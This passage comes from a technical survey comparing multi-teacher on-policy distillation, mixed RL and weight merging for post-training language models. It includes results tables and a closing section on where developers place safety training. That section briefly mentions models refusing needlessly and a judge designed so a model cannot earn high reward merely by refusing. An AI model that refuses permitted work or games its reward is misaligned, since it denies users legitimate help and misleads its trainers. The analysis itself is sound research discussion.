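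where $h_t$ is the prompt and the answer up to token *t*, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_d$ is the specialist for domain *d*.

Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the specialist gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The loss at that point is 0.51 if the student gives each token 50%, but only 0.11 if it gives the first token 100%. The loss therefore does little to stop a student from dropping a specialist's less common choices.

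The student here gets feedback on every token, whereas RL often gives one reward for a whole answer. The specialists have separate weights, so they cannot overwrite one another. But the last stage still trains the student jointly to match the specialists' predictions, so the developer has to decide how much each domain should count.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced the mixed RL stage of V3.2 with this distillation method. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists, each with SFT and RL, and distilled them into one student. Its stated reason is that distillation avoids the performance loss often seen with mixed RL or with merging the specialists' weights. The description of the method gives no scores for either alternative.

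DeepSeek does explain why it computes the loss over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Many developers save computation by comparing the student and specialist only on the token that the student wrote. In the two-token example, this estimates the loss as either −0.59 or 1.61, although the true loss is 0.51. DeepSeek found that such noise often made training unstable.

Several other developers now use the method:

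- Solar Open 2, a model with about 250 billion weights, goes through SFT and mixed RL before its developers train twelve specialists and distil them into one model, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).
- The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the distillation of five specialists. Its developers wanted to avoid a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain harms another, and which they associate with weight merging and sequential SFT.
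- The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives reasons against both older schedules for a model small enough to run on a phone. Mixed RL has to reconcile competing updates, and with sequential training the result may depend on the order.

Developers who train in sequence have adopted distillation too. According to *ACLArena*, the teachers for Nemotron-Cascade 2 are the checkpoints from its sequence of RL stages that did best on each kind of test. GLM-5's training ends with distillation to recover abilities that declined during earlier stages.

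Distillation also makes it easier to divide work among teams. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) points out that separate teams can improve their specialists independently, whereas changing the training for one domain in a mixed run may mean retuning the entire run. A company might reasonably choose distillation for this reason even if mixed RL produced an equally good model.

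The training method may also matter less than the data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) changes neither the sequence of SFT, RL and distillation nor the algorithms, and attributes essentially all its gains to better tasks and training environments.

### Controlled comparisons with mixed RL and weight merging

Weight merging needs no further training. The developer subtracts the shared model's weights from each specialist's, multiplies the differences by a chosen factor and adds the results to the shared model's weights.

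Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) compared merging, mixed RL and distillation on a 3-billion-parameter model in *Open-MOPD*. They started with SFT on mathematics, code and instruction following, then used RL to train a specialist in each. The last column of the table below gives the share of the specialists' average improvement that each method achieved in a single model.

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Share of improvement |
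|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model after SFT | 18.0 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 0% |
| Three separate specialists | 24.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 100% |
| Mixed RL | 21.6 | 18.8 | 46.5 | 49.3% |
| Weight merging | 22.3 | 22.4 | 46.6 | 71.7% |
| Plain distillation | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 35.6% |
| Balanced distillation | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 83.4% |

Plain distillation did worse than mixed RL. Its largest shortfall was in instruction following, mainly because the answers there were short. Instruction prompts made up 20.3% of the total, but their answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 in the other two domains. Because the loss was averaged over tokens, instruction following contributed only 0.99% of the loss.

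Gao, Chi and colleagues multiplied the loss on every instruction token by about 33 to give each domain a third of the token weight in the loss. This raised the overall score by 1.17 points, almost entirely through instruction following. But the balance didn't last, because each domain's influence on the updates shrank along with the differences between the student and that domain's specialist. With equal token weights, instruction following's share of this influence fell from 49% to about 9% within 25 updates.

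The full method gives more weight to the domains where the student is still furthest from its specialist, much as MAXRIGHT does with SFT and DPO. Training collapsed under the opposite rule, which gives more weight to domains with small remaining differences. The full method also recalculates the student's probabilities before each update, because several updates share one set of answers.

They also tested whether the specialists disagreed. For each token the student wrote, they compared the highest and lowest probabilities the three specialists gave it. The highest was more than 2.7 times the lowest on only 0.62% of tokens. When they left the tokens with the most disagreement out of the loss, the final score fell by 0.5 to 0.8 points. By this measure, conflict between the objectives was probably not the main problem.

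The result for mixed RL is less conclusive, because better balancing might have helped it too and the distilled model needed three separate RL runs before its own training began. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, mixed RL recovered most of the specialists' gains in all eight combinations of model and task set, and it came close to or surpassed the specialists on two of the four models. Merging recovered 99.0% of the gains on a model with 8 billion parameters and 87.3% on one with 1.7 billion.

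### When specialists drift further apart

Merging probably works best when the specialists have moved only a short way from the shared model. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case at the Chinese company Kuaishou. They trained six specialists from a model with 35 billion weights, using large amounts of SFT followed by RL. The best of three merging methods recovered 42.3% of the specialists' gains, while plain distillation recovered 30.0%. Plain distillation also lowered the score on one group of business tasks from 72.9 to 69.3, although one of the teachers specialized in those tasks.

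Their own method recovered 97.0%. It starts from the average of the shared model and all the specialists. This average is a poor final model but a better starting point for distillation. Before averaging, the student's 32 most probable next tokens overlapped with a specialist's by 69% to 86%, depending on the domain. Averaging raised this overlap by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. The method also trains mostly on prompts that a specialist can solve and the shared model cannot, and it gives each domain equal weight. It ends with a short extra stage for any ability that still lags.

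These percentages make the differences in performance look larger than they are. The specialists were only 3.6 points better than the shared model on average, so the full method gained 3.5 points and the best merging method gained 1.5. Most of the tests are internal to the company, and the comparison doesn't include mixed RL.

Distillation can also repair a model after sequential training. *ACLArena* trained a model in four stages, then distilled the checkpoint from the end of each stage into the final model. It compared this with SFT on answers from separately trained specialists and with averaging the four checkpoints.

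| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search (Natural Questions) | E-commerce (τ³-Retail) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |
| End of the sequence | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| With distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| With SFT | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Averaged weights | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |

Distillation recovered most of the lost mathematics and search ability with little loss in the other two domains. SFT recovered slightly more of both but lost 31 points on instruction following. The researchers also got scores close to the specialists' in three of the four domains by keeping separate LoRA adapters and choosing among them for each task, which avoids some of the competition for shared weights.

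The recovery depended on using all four teachers. When the researchers distilled only the search checkpoint into the model from the e-commerce stage, the search score rose from 14.6 to 48.4, but the e-commerce score fell from 34.0 to 15.8. They describe e-commerce ability as largely preserved, which the scores do not support. Distillation from one teacher is another stage in a sequence and can cause forgetting like any other stage.

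### Abilities that no specialist covers

A student can match every specialist on the training domains and still lose other abilities. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, looked for such losses in Qwen3-8B. They trained specialists on three sets of mathematics problems, some as easy as grade-school arithmetic, and also tested the students on competition problems.

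On the easier tests, the distilled students scored close to their teachers. On the competition problems, students taught by several specialists scored 11.2 points below the original model on average, and models trained with mixed RL on the same combinations of data scored 15.7 points below it.

The way the tests were grouped exaggerates the drop. A test counted as outside the training distribution if any of the three specialists scored no more than 97% of the original model's score on it, so the grouping selected tests on which RL had already done damage. This matters less in another experiment, where the teacher was Qwen3-32B, a larger model that was generally better than the student. Students trained on its predictions still ended 3.0 points below their starting level on the harder tests.

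With the same large teacher, replacing a tenth of the grade-school problems with more varied ones produced a student that beat the original model on all five tests. However, the size of the improvement is uncertain because the AIME results in this experiment count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, while the earlier AIME results average over the attempts.

Combining two abilities in one task was also difficult. A student taught coding and the use of long documents improved on both, but its score on questions about long code stayed at 44.0, below its two teachers (50.0 and 58.0) and a model trained with mixed RL (46.0). In a small arithmetic experiment, mixed RL eventually overtook distillation on combinations of operations that neither had trained on. RL checks whether an answer is correct, whereas distillation only measures how closely the student follows a teacher that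 may be wrong.

One remedy is to use an earlier checkpoint of the student as a teacher. Liang and colleagues report that NVIDIA did this with Nemotron 3 Ultra for areas that no specialist covered. Liang and colleagues similarly use a frozen copy of their averaged starting model to supervise about a sixth of the new prompts in each batch. This works much like a KL penalty on prompts chosen to represent old abilities.

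Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on a student model that had learned from a specialist in grade-school mathematics. They added coding prompts with the original model as the teacher. The student's average score on AIME 2025 rose from 60.8 to 67.5, compared with 65.8 for the original model, and its grade-school score fell by only 0.2. The AIME gain is 16 more correct answers in 240 attempts at 30 problems, so some of it could be chance. Scores improved on five of eight tests outside the training domain.

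### Where safety enters

Developers place safety training at very different points. Llama 2 was trained on helpfulness and safety together. Its SFT data included safety examples, and its RL stage used a separate reward model for each objective. The safety score determined the reward if the prompt concerned safety or the answer's safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score determined it otherwise.

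The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained SafeWork-R1, released in 2025, first on general ability and then on safety and general ability jointly. Microsoft left much of this work until the end of training for MAI-Thinking-1. According to *ACLArena*, the model learns from the filtered answers of several specialist models and then goes through a light RL stage on safety, needless refusals and style. That stage includes some science and coding data to protect reasoning.

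| Model | Where safety training takes place | What the model trains on alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | SFT and RL | Helpfulness |
| Nemotron-Cascade | SFT and the first of five RL stages | Helpfulness and other human preferences |
| SafeWork-R1 | RL, after a stage on general ability | General ability |
| A.X K2 | SFT and the later RL stages | Instructions, human preferences and tool use |
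| MAI-Thinking-1 | A final RL stage | Style, fewer needless refusals, some science and coding |

MiniMax-M2 is missing from the table because safety is not one of the four domains in its RL mixture.

Nemotron-Cascade's developers trained the model on harmlessness before running four stages of RL on other abilities. After each stage, they tested knowledge, chat, instruction following, mathematics and code, but not whether the model refuses harmful requests. Their finding that later stages rarely harm earlier abilities therefore does not extend to refusals.

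The A.X K2 schedule keeps safety in the mixture late in training, when less training remains that could overwrite it. Safety examples make up only 0.9% of its SFT data, so the RL stages may matter more for safety. In those stages, a language model judges both how harmful and how informative each answer is, so that the model being trained doesn't earn a high reward merely for refusing. The main evaluation covers six areas, from mathematics to tool use, but not safety.

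The controlled comparisons of distillation by Gao, Chi and colleagues; Liang and colleagues; and Wang, Zhou and colleagues did not include a safety specialist. Adding one could worsen the imbalance between domains, because refusals are often only a few sentences long. If a fifth of the prompts called for refusals of 100 tokens and the rest for answers of 10,500, safety would supply about 0.2% of a loss averaged over tokens. A developer who distils a safety specialist would need to correct for this imbalance and test refusals separately from the average score.
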